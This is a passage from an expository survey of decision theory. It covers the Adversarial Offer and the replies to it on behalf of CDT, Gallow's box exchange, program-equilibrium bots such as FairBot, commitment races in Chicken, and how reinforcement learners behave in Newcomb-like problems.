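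But whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the seller gains $0.25. A follower of EDT does this second calculation before choosing, so she doesn't buy a box.

Once he has paid, the buyer, like the seller, thinks his box is empty with probability 0.75. That makes it worth 75 cents, while the other box is worth at least $2.25. He could have predicted before paying that he would regret the purchase.

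### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal decision theorist might object that appealing to an "expected" loss begs the question, since the two theories calculate expectations differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a version in which the loss is certain.

Letting the buyer undo his purchase for a small fee, say 10 cents, works only if he doesn't expect the offer. He would accept it, because the 90 cents he gets back is more than his box is worth to him. But if he knows the offer is coming, he foresees that buying a box will just cost him 10 cents and doesn't buy one, so the extra choice has to come before the purchase.

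Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

A follower of CDT reasons that if he doesn't pay, he will buy one of the boxes on Tuesday. He may not know which one, but he expects to lose 25 cents on average. Paying 20 cents is better, so he pays. He has then lost money for certain, when he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers.

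His two valuations differ because on Monday he considers what will be in whichever box he buys, while on Tuesday he considers each box separately. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, and that the seller errs only by naming the wrong box. Then each box has an even chance of containing $3, but the box he buys has only a 1 in 4 chance.

Any theory might recommend the Monday payment to someone who expects to use CDT on Tuesday. An EDT follower who knew she would switch to CDT overnight would also pay, and a wife who shares the buyer's bank account would pay on his behalf. If the seller expects him to buy a box, she hopes he will refuse to pay the fee, since she makes 25 cents on average from a purchase and only 20 from the fee. The mistake, if there is one, comes on Tuesday, when the buyer ignores what his choice indicates about the forecast. Ahmed makes the same complaint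 about CDT in Newcomb Insurance.

The seller doesn't need to know more about the boxes than the buyer does, because a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. This answers the objection that the arrangement isn't a Dutch book because the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

### An unpredictable buyer

To exploit a follower of CDT in this way, the seller only has to predict his choice slightly better than chance, because she can adjust the prize. He will buy one of the two boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and puts M dollars in the box she expects him to leave. He is willing to buy if M is above 2, because he gives at least one box at least an even chance of being full. She makes a profit on average if her expected payout, (1/2 − ε)M, is less than the $1 price. Both conditions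 hold for any M between 2 and 2/(1 − 2ε). If she is right 51% of the time, for example, she can put in $2.02. The buyer then expects to gain at least one cent, while the seller expects to gain about one cent at his expense.

Most people are at least that predictable, even when it harms them. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with a similar structure. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

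It would be strange for a defender to say that anyone this predictable isn't really following CDT. If the seller has read the code of a deterministic computer program, she can predict it perfectly however it reasons, so on the defender's view no such program could count as following CDT.

### Tossing a coin

A buyer can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller does not predict or see the result, the box he buys contains $3 at least half the time, and he gains at least 50 cents on average.

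CDT allows the toss but doesn't recommend it. The value of choosing by coin is an average of the values of the two purchases, so it can't be higher than the value of the better one. The buyer has a reason to consider tossing only when the boxes seem equally good, and even then he may break the tie in some other way, such as by taking the box whose label comes first. The seller can exploit such a habit. She might also break the tie herself by adding a cent to one box.

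The seller can also try to deter the buyer from tossing a coin, for example by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss. She may foresee that he will toss the coin even though she can't foresee how it will land. But a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty may buy neither. If his credence that they are both empty is r, he can be sure only that one of the boxes is full with probability at least (1 − r)/2. With a $3 prize, this guarantees him a purchase that looks profitable only if r is below 1/3. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller raise the prize to compensate. At r = 1/2 she would have to offer more than $4, and she would profit only if she foresaw his purchase more than 75% of the time.

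The other, simpler method is for the seller to watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so by the causal formula he loses about $1 whenever the toss leads to a purchase. He therefore won't toss the coin, and he faces the original problem again. Detecting a coin toss doesn't seem harder than predicting a choice, so someone who accepts Newcomb's problem can't easily reject this version as far-fetched.

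### Requiring a choice to be stable

CDT's advice to buy a box depends on the credences the buyer had before he made up his mind. Suppose instead that he must choose only a ratifiable act. Let x be his credence that he will buy the first box, with the remainder on the second, and again suppose that the seller's mistakes always name the other box. The causal formula gives:

| | First box | Second box | Nothing |
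|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to buy the first (x = 1) | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
| Evenly divided (x = 1/2) | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Sure to buy the second (x = 0) | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |

If he is sure he will buy one box, he prefers the other. If he is sure he will buy nothing, he thinks each box contains $3 with probability at least 0.75, which makes each worth at least $1.25, so he prefers to buy one. None of his three options is therefore ratifiable.

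If the buyer has a coin and the seller can't foresee that he will toss it, tossing it is ratifiable and earns him at least 50 cents on average. If the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss, tossing is no longer ratifiable, because a buyer certain to toss would rather buy nothing. The theory then has no ratifiable option to recommend.

Schwarz accepts the stability requirement and thinks it defeats the objection. On his version of CDT, the buyer can't rationally choose to buy either box or to buy neither, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer is in the same position as someone tossing a coin, so he profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT, who leaves with nothing.

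If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz says that buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, which would remove the problem. He can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option here. In that case, a person who expects to buy a box for some reason should pay the 20 cents to protect himself. But CDT would not have recommended buying the box, so the sure loss would depend on a choice that CDT did not recommend.

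This is a fair reply to the charge that CDT *recommends* losing money, but it is less helpful to a predictable buyer, who still needs to know what to do on Tuesday. Schwarz's judgement that the buyer should buy nothing seems right, but it doesn't follow from the causal formula. For anyone who is certain of not buying, the formula values both boxes above their price.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that theories with stable advice also have a drawback, because no plausible one satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle says that if someone would prefer one option whether or not some event occurred, she must also prefer it when she doesn't know whether it occurred.

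Ratifiability does not protect an agent against every sure loss either. Schwarz discusses a case of Ahmed's in which an agent may press a button. Pressing wins her $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that she would not press, and loses her $1 if it forecast that she would. She may then bet that the forecast was right, which wins her 50 cents if it was and loses her $1.50 if it was not.

| | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
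|---|---|---|
| Presses, then bets | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Doesn't press, then bets | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Doesn't press or bet | $0 | $0 |

She trusts the predictor, so she will bet whether or not she presses. If she is certain that she will press, she expects to lose 50 cents, but she thinks that if she didn't press, she would bet on a wrong forecast and lose $1.50. Pressing is therefore ratifiable, although it leads to a certain loss that she could avoid by doing nothing. Not pressing is also ratifiable, and it is better because if she is certain that she won't press, she expects to win 50 cents. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her not to press. Permissive CDT, which did better on continuing with plans, allows her to press and take the certain loss.

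### Beliefs that are not single numbers

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider another repair more promising. Perhaps the buyer should have a set of probability distributions over what the boxes contain, rather than one exact credence. On some of these distributions the first box is probably empty, and on others the second is. He would then judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it, which economists call the *maxmin* rule.

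Suppose the set includes one distribution that gives probability 0.75 to the seller having predicted the first box, and another that gives probability 0.75 to her having predicted the second. Each box is then worth −25 cents in its worst case, so the buyer buys nothing, which is worth $0. On Monday he foresees this and doesn't pay to opt out, so the rule prevents both losses. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more on every distribution in the set.

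His protection depends on how wide the set is. A box is worth 2 − 3p to him, which is negative only if p is above 2/3. If the most extreme distributions gave each box a probability of 0.6, its worst case would still be worth +20 cents, and he would buy. But if the set includes the seller's actual accuracy for each box, changing the prize won't help her. With accuracy a and prize M, the worst case for a box is (1 − a)M − 1. This is the negative of the seller's expected profit, so he declines whenever she would profit.

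The rule is open to two objections. At least one of the boxes is certain to contain $3, so buying the first box and buying the second are roughly complementary bets. Someone with a single probability distribution will always accept one of two such bets at a low enough price, and some philosophers think every rational agent should, though Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise beliefs need not. A critic can also ask why a buyer who has good reason to think the boxes equally likely to be full should ignore that estimate and plan for the worst.

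### Following the policy one would have chosen on Monday

The buyer is sure to lose money because his Monday self and his Tuesday self disagree. He could avoid the loss by choosing a whole policy on Monday and sticking to it on Tuesday. His four possible policies are to pay to opt out, buy the first box, buy the second box, or refuse both offers. Refusing both offers leaves him 20 cents better off than opting out, whatever the seller predicted, so he will not pay to opt out on Monday.

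He won't choose to refuse both offers, though. The prediction is already in place on Monday, so the causal formula gives an expected value of $0.50 or more to at least one policy of buying a box. He therefore turns down the opt-out, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, up from 20 before. Choosing policies makes no difference when the seller makes the Adversarial Offer without an earlier choice, because the buyer then has only one decision to make.

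He would avoid both losses if he chose his policy from a standpoint before Sunday. Buying a box would then be worth −25 cents by the causal formula too, because his policy would influence the prediction. But the same standpoint would make him take one box in Newcomb's problem whenever he could have adopted his policy before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that an irrelevant earlier decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, could then change what he should do. They also find it unclear what the modified theory should recommend if the buyer's wife decides whether to opt out instead.

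### Accepting the loss

The remaining defence is to accept that CDT loses money in these problems but deny that this makes it wrong. One could claim that CDT was never meant for such cases. This claim is awkward because CDT's supporters value it for its verdict in Newcomb's problem, which is very similar. It also leaves open what a predictable agent should do. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of artificial agents run by a computer program.

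A causal decision theorist could also doubt that Dutch books reveal irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and that it would be odd to accept them for that purpose but reject them when they count against causal decision theory. Someone who accepts expected utility for other reasons, such as Hammond's argument from decision trees, can avoid this reply.

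One could say that agents have to evaluate their choices differently at different times. Two-boxers say this about someone who would have bound herself to one box before the prediction, and followers of EDT say it about someone who has looked into transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both defences because in each case the agent has lost a kind of control over the box. But the buyer loses no such control between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction is in place on both days and the buyer learns nothing about it overnight.

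That difference is real, but it doesn't show that only CDT leads to losses of this kind. In Wells's coin-toss game, a follower of EDT pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light. Refusing to pay and then taking the box for free would leave her exactly $2,000 better off however the coin landed, just as refusing both offers would leave the buyer 20 cents better off. Her two points of view differ because she would see the light if she didn't pay. But she would do the same thing whichever way the light was set, so it is hard to see why the light should excuse her when the buyer has no excuse.

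The replies differ in which of the two losses they stop:

| Reply | Average loss on Tuesday | Sure loss on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the buyer | Stopped | Stopped |
| He tosses a coin, and the seller can't detect or foresee it | Stopped, though CDT only permits the toss | Stopped if he expects to toss |
| He tosses a coin only if CDT allows it, and the seller empties the boxes if she sees a toss | Remains | Remains |
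| He chooses only ratifiable acts, with no undetectable coin | No advice on what to do | Remains if he expects to buy |
| He has imprecise beliefs and uses the maxmin rule | Stopped if the set is wide enough | Stopped if the set is wide enough |
| He chooses a policy on Monday | Remains | Stopped |
| He accepts the loss | Remains | Remains |

### Gallow's exchange

A follower of CDT also pays to lose in Gallow's three-box exchange. The box the predictor expects her to end up with is empty, the next holds $100, and the one after that holds a bill for $100.

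The predictor needn't be perfect for her to pay the $60 and swap. Suppose she holds box A and can swap it for B. Swapping leaves her $40 better off if the predictor expected her to end up with A or B, and $260 worse off if it expected C. She therefore swaps as long as she thinks the chance that it expected C is less than 2 in 15.

Choosing her first box more carefully doesn't help. She knows that she will swap, and Schwarz's restatement of the payoffs gives her these results:

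| First box, and what she swaps it for | Predictor expected her to end with B | Expected C | Expected A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −$60 | −$160 | +$40 |
| B, then C | +$40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| C, then A | −$160 | +$40 | −$60 |

If she is sure of taking A first, she would rather take B. If she is sure of B, she would rather take C, and if she is sure of C, she would rather take A. When all three forecasts seem equally likely, each first box is worth −$60. Schwarz finds this more troubling than the Adversarial Offer because no first box is a worse choice than the others. The $60 therefore doesn't correct any mistake, whereas the buyer who pays on Monday in the Adversarial Offer is protecting himself against a purchase he could simply decline.

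The case requires a predictor that can foresee an arbitrary pick. Otherwise, the box she picked would give her no evidence about where the money was. All three boxes would then be worth nothing on average, and she would keep the one she had.

Her preferences also seem to reverse. Before she takes a box, if the three forecasts are equally likely, each plan without a swap is worth $0 on average and each plan with a swap is worth −$60. Yet once she has a box, she wants to swap. Schwarz denies that she really changes her mind. Suppose she considers in advance whether to swap whatever box she takes. If the predictor expected a swap, her box will hold a bill for $100 and the next one will be empty. If it expected no swap, her box will be empty and the next will hold $100. In both cases swapping gains her $100 for $60, so she should prefer to swap even before she takes a box.

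So whether her preferences reverse depends on whether she thinks about "my box" or box A, much as the buyer's estimate depended on whether he thought about "the box I buy". Schwarz can say she is consistent about the first question. A critic can answer that she would also have preferred any of the plans without a swap, and that she pays $60 because she doesn't consider those questions together.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow adds that the case appears to make CDT violate two general principles. Under the first, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, removing options that an agent wouldn't choose should not change how she ranks the others. Under the second, she should choose the same way whether she decides one step at a time or picks a whole plan at once. Gallow shows that the violations lead to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty, but urges caution about condemning CDT for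 this. He thinks causal decision theorists need a better account of when a choice among a few options counts as part of a choice among more options, and that with such an account they won't violate either principle.

When the agent holds A and considers swapping it for B, she knows that she took A, which is evidence about what the predictor put in each box. Her decision may therefore differ from her original choice with C removed, though the two seem the same. If they do differ, she hasn't ranked the same options in two ways, although she is still $60 poorer.

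### Is any theory free of such conflicts?

Ahmed takes the sequential losses, including the one in Newcomb Insurance, as a reason to prefer EDT. Gerard Rothfus has questioned this comparison in several works. In the conference talk that became *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, he used an example from Brian Skyrms to argue that followers of EDT are hardly any more consistent. In a 2020 note, which PhilPeople lists as *Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision*, he proves that Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, the standard one, is dynamically consistent within a restricted class of problems, but he describes its overall record as mixed.

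*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) extends the charge of inconsistency to every theory that satisfies its two postulates, given the same assumptions about belief. A critic of CDT who accepts both postulates and those assumptions therefore has to explain why the inconsistency in her own theory is less serious. However, EDT does not lose money in the Adversarial Offer, and neither does CDT with the maxmin rule and sufficiently imprecise beliefs.

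A defender of CDT can instead revise the assumptions about belief. The argument that CDT recommends buying a box assumes that on Tuesday the buyer has settled credences about what the seller predicted and doesn't revise them while deciding. Schwarz rejects this assumption when he requires an act to look best at the time of choice, but he then has to accept that sometimes no act does.

The plan-based version of CDT that Rothfus proposed in 2022 values present and future acts in the same way. The buyer in the opt-out case values them differently. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence of what the seller predicted, but on Tuesday he ignores that evidence. If he valued the purchase causally on Monday too, he would expect to gain at least 50 cents from the better box, so he would refuse to opt out and then buy it. His plan and his acts would agree, but he would lose 25 cents on average,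 five cents more than the inconsistent buyer who pays the fee.

Making CDT dynamically consistent is not enough to protect the buyer from the seller. To stop losing money on average, the buyer has to change how he values the purchase on Tuesday.

A forthcoming paper on Rothfus's page at PhilPeople, *Deference and Decision*, identifies another conflict. It considers two principles:

- An agent should never use the value of events that her evidence rules out to assess what to do.
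- If she knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, she should already do the same.

The paper shows that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree. EDT and CDT trivially meet that condition, so each must violate at least one of the principles, as must any compromise between them.

A follower of UDT violates the first principle in counterfactual mugging, because she still counts the $10,000 she would have received after heads when she has already seen tails. The theorem does not cover her, since she pays when EDT and CDT agree that she should refuse. A follower of EDT seems to violate the second principle when she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since she knows that if she could see inside the opaque box, she would take both. The second principle is close to Arntzenius's argument about the better-informed friend, and those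 who reject his argument will probably reject the principle too. The first is close to separability, which resolute choosers and followers of UDT already reject. Anyone who finds both principles compelling must reject a verdict on which CDT and EDT agree.

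## Contests between decision procedures

In the Adversarial Offer, only the seller makes predictions about the other side. When each side can predict the other, how well a decision procedure does depends on the procedure the other side uses. Researchers have studied these contests through mathematical analysis, simulations and experiments with learning programs.

### Programs that compare their texts

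Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to choose for her. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Both players could submit the following program:

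*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and she would get at most 1, so neither player can gain by changing only her own program. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, and Tennenholtz calls it a *program equilibrium* when the choices are programs.

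He extends the method to games with any number of players. Each program carries out an agreed plan if all the texts match, and if one player submits something different, the other programs hold her payoff as low as they can. Players can therefore sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the minimum the others could hold her to. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, so they can sustain mutual cooperation, but also a lopsided plan in which one player always cooperates and the other defects a quarter of the time, which gives them 1.5 and 2.25 respectively. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's programs makes cooperation possible for the players but doesn't guarantee it.

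The cooperation is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program makes the other defect against it. Two players who write the same rule in different words therefore both defect and get 1 each.

### Programs that look for proofs

A program could instead work out what its opponent will do. If two programs try to do this by running each other, neither ever finishes, because each run starts another. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and otherwise defects.

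When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It might seem that they could just as well both defect, but Löb's theorem, which made it hard for an agent to approve a successor like itself, rules this out. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true.
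3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can prove S, so it can prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The theorem helps here because the FairBots only need a proof of one particular statement. The argument doesn't require the two programs' texts to match, so they can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if these have enough in common. If arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats a pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium. If one player switches to another program, the remaining FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the new program cooperates.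 The player who switched then gets 2, and otherwise gets at most 1.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

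| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares texts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues use a joking example to suggest that not exploiting an opponent that always cooperates need not count in FairBot's favor. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, but cold viruses are very unlikely to do this, so on paper she is playing a prisoner's dilemma against something that always cooperates. She still has no reason to repay the virus by going out and spreading it.

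No program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every opponent, because for any program there can be an opponent that defects only against its users. Barasz and colleagues also consider a narrower class of programs, which base their decisions only on what they can prove about how their opponents treat them and certain simpler programs. Even there, if two programs in the class ever act differently towards some member, a third member cooperates with one and defects against the other. One program in the class cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot does badly against it, although it is hard to imagine why anyone would write such a program. As with Skalse's boxes, a single defeat is therefore weak evidence against a program unless there is some reason to expect that opponent.

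Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids endless simulation in a different way. His program cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 1%, then when two copies meet, the chain of simulations has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping at each step, so it always ends eventually. The last program in the chain cooperates, and the others copy it. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates 1% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.99. Oesterheld compares it to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike.

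### Choosing a program and choosing an act

All these programs require access to their opponent's code and a guarantee that it is the code the computer will run. Comparing texts requires nothing else, but searching for proofs also requires a trustworthy formal system and enough time, and simulation requires the ability to run the opponent and to randomise. Barasz and colleagues say that their results don't yet show that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and the searches might take impossibly long. They say human mind-reading bears only the slightest resemblance to this set-up.

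Barasz and colleagues drew on rivals to CDT and EDT for the idea, and they liken the game to Newcomb's problem. But a follower of CDT could still submit FairBot, because the program she submits *causes* her opponent's program to cooperate or defect. She is like someone in Newcomb's problem who can bind herself before the predictor makes its forecast. CDT and FDT would disagree only if she had to choose an act after the other program had read her code. The equilibria show that it can be good to build conditional cooperation into a program, and Parfit could accept this without changing his view of rational acts.

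Participants in the online discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* disagree about whether this matters. One holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. Another replies that this settles the question by definition. A theory of wise decisions would still have to specify what an agent should do when she knows that her opponent has read her code, so programs that read each other can't be wholly irrelevant to it.

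### Players who foresee the whole game

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies one-boxing to games in which players move in turn. In one game, Peter can walk away, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, so that they get 1 each, or cheat, so that she gets 2 and he loses 1. By the usual reasoning, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. The paper instead asks which outcome could occur if both players had foreseen it. It eliminates cheating, because Peter would have walked away if he had foreseen it. Trusting Mary then gets Peter 1 instead of 0, so he trusts her and she cooperates. The paper proves that this procedure always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for everyone, in finite games without chance moves where each player sees all earlier moves and is never indifferent between outcomes.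 The procedure assumes that the whole solution, including every player's reasoning, is common knowledge. A two-boxer will object that once Peter has trusted Mary, she can take the 2 whatever he foresaw. The proof doesn't address this, because it applies only to games in which every player is a one-boxer.

### Races to commit first

Mutual prediction can also encourage agents to commit themselves too soon. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives Row's payoff first:

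| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row goes straight | 5, 1 | −15, −15 |

Suppose Row can lock her steering wheel so that she must go straight, and Column sees her do it. He now gets 1 by swerving and −15 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 5. If he had locked his wheel first, he would have got 5. Each therefore wants to commit before the other.

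Now suppose both drivers have a lock, and neither can see whether the other has used it until after making their own choice about locking. If neither uses the lock, both will swerve. If only one does, the other will see this in time to swerve. If both do, they crash. The payoffs for locking and waiting are then the same as those for going straight and swerving, so the drivers face another game of Chicken over whether to lock.

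Let s be the probability that the other driver locks. Locking is worth 5(1 − s) − 15s = 5 − 20s, and waiting is worth 3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s. Locking is better if s is below 1/9. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will lock, she values locking at 4 and waiting at 2.9, so both lock and each gets −15. If both knew the odds and locked with probability 1/9, neither would have a reason to change. They would crash once in 81 meetings on average and get about 2.78 each, less than the 3 they would get if nobody had a lock.

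A driver who wants to be sure of committing first has to commit early, perhaps before she knows anything about the other driver. But the less she knows, the harder it is for her to tell whether he has already committed.

Even without mechanical locks, two resolute drivers who had each planned to go straight would crash because they kept to their plans. If one of them had dropped her plan on seeing the other coming, she would have got 1 instead of −15. So an agent who carries out her plans doesn't always do better than one who abandons them. Keeping to a commitment helps when the other side can see it and is still free to respond.

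Choosing policies in advance, as UDT recommends, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Row adopts the policy of going straight even if she sees that Column has committed himself. If he foresees this and gives way, she gets 5. If he has adopted the same policy, they crash. Each player's best policy depends on what that player believed about the other before observing anything. Two followers of FDT who knew that they reasoned identically would compare 3 with −15 and swerve, but this doesn't help agents who reason differently or don't know that they reason alike.

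A defender of consistency can say that the plan was the mistake and a conditional plan would have been better. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses conditional commitments that benefit everyone who makes them, such as contracts that bind each party only if the other is bound. Competing sellers do something similar when they promise to match each other's prices. This can make the monopoly price best for all the sellers, but not for their customers.

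Each driver could submit a program that swerves if the other driver's program has the same text and otherwise goes straight. A driver who submitted a different program instead would get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium in which both get 3. But two drivers who wrote the same rule in slightly different words would each go straight and get −15, a much larger loss from a trivial difference than in the prisoner's dilemma.

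The drivers can also compete over which plan their conditional programs will carry out. Tennenholtz's result implies that such programs can support any plan that gives each driver at least 1. Row could therefore submit a program that carries out a plan only if it gives her 5, and Column could submit one that does so only if it gives him 5. Barasz and colleagues recognise that their programs would face such bargaining problems in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't offer a solution.

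### An evolutionary contest

Topper (2020) had FDT and CDT compete in an evolutionary simulation, where the success of one generation's agents affects how common their type is in the next. Topper reports that FDT does well both in classical games and in the predictor problems its supporters designed it for.

A simple calculation shows why transparency matters in such a contest. Suppose agents meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and everyone can tell who follows which theory. A share f of the agents follow FDT and the rest follow CDT. FDT agents cooperate with one another and defect against CDT agents, who always defect. FDT agents then average 2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f, and CDT agents average 1. FDT has the advantage however rare it is, and its lead grows as it spreads. If nobody could tell the theories apart, FDT agents would have to decide whether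 to cooperate with everyone, including many agents who would exploit them. As in Gauthier's model, the result would then depend on how many other FDT agents they expected to meet.

The contest did not include EDT. In the transparent version of this game, followers of EDT would probably cooperate with one another too, since each would treat her own choice as evidence about a partner who reasons as she does. A contest between FDT and EDT needs problems on which they disagree, such as XOR blackmail, where followers of EDT pay and do worse on average than agents who refuse. Each theory's success would then depend on how often the simulation included such problems.

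An evolutionary contest can show which procedures spread in a given environment. A two-boxer can reply, as he does to the riches argument, that an environment may reward irrational choices. This reply is less satisfying if the environment resembles his own, so it matters whether agents outside a simulation can recognise one another's theories.

### What a learning program settles on

A learning program can start without a decision theory, try different acts, record the rewards and come to favour the acts that have brought the most reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied value-based learners, a common kind of program that estimates how much reward each act will bring in each situation. In a Newcomb-like environment, the rewards depend both on the act the learner performs and on its policy, which gives the probability of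 choosing each act.

They give the example of a self-driving car. If it chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and the records might show that careful driving was better. But if all cars of that type drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and start cutting them off, so the records from the random trial would make a careful policy look better than it is.

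In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average for the policy |
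|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Whatever its policy, the learner gets 5 more when it takes both boxes than when it takes one. It therefore takes both more often, which makes the opaque box empty more often. If it settles on a policy, it will be two-boxing, which averages 5, although always taking one box would average 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, under which no other act would bring more reward than the acts it already takes. The learner must keep trying every act from time to time, its estimates must become accurate for any policy it settles on, and it must eventually almost always pick the act with the highest estimate. If some other act did bring more reward, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would change.

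The outcome need not be the best ratifiable policy. Suppose two players who always use the same policy as each other get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Choosing B every time is ratifiable, because a player who sometimes tries A while the other chooses B gets nothing on those occasions. Settling on B is consistent with permissive CDT, which allows any ratifiable option, but not with best-equilibrium CDT, which would require A.

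The two-boxing result depends on both the learner and the predictor. A learner that stops trying other acts can keep one-boxing because it never learns that taking both boxes would bring 5 more. And if the predictor foresees the learner's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one where reward depends only on the act. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing would average 9 and two-boxing 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so a value-based learner would learn to take one box. The same program can therefore choose as either theory recommends, depending on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which programs learned the value of whole policies. Those programs settled on the policy that EDT ranks highest among the ones they considered.

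Sometimes a learner never settles on a policy. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. If dying in either city is equally bad, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. A learner that nearly always picks its current favourite can't settle on this policy, but one that randomises more and reduces the randomness slowly can. In simulations where death in Aleppo was easier, worth 5 instead of 0, the second kind reliably reached the only ratifiable policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and is also the best policy in this problem.

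For another problem, Bell and colleagues prove that even learners of the second kind can't settle on the only ratifiable policy, because their estimates push them away when they get near it. They also ran learners on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner, and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The learners that favoured one act at a time kept switching between moves, and each stretch on one move lasted longer than the one before.

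These theorems describe what a learner will do, not what it ought to do. They don't support two-boxing, since the learner ends up two-boxing without any beliefs about causes and gets half of what it could have had. But someone who builds a value-based learner and expects it to one-box because one-boxing pays more may find that it two-boxes instead.

### An agent that plans for the worst

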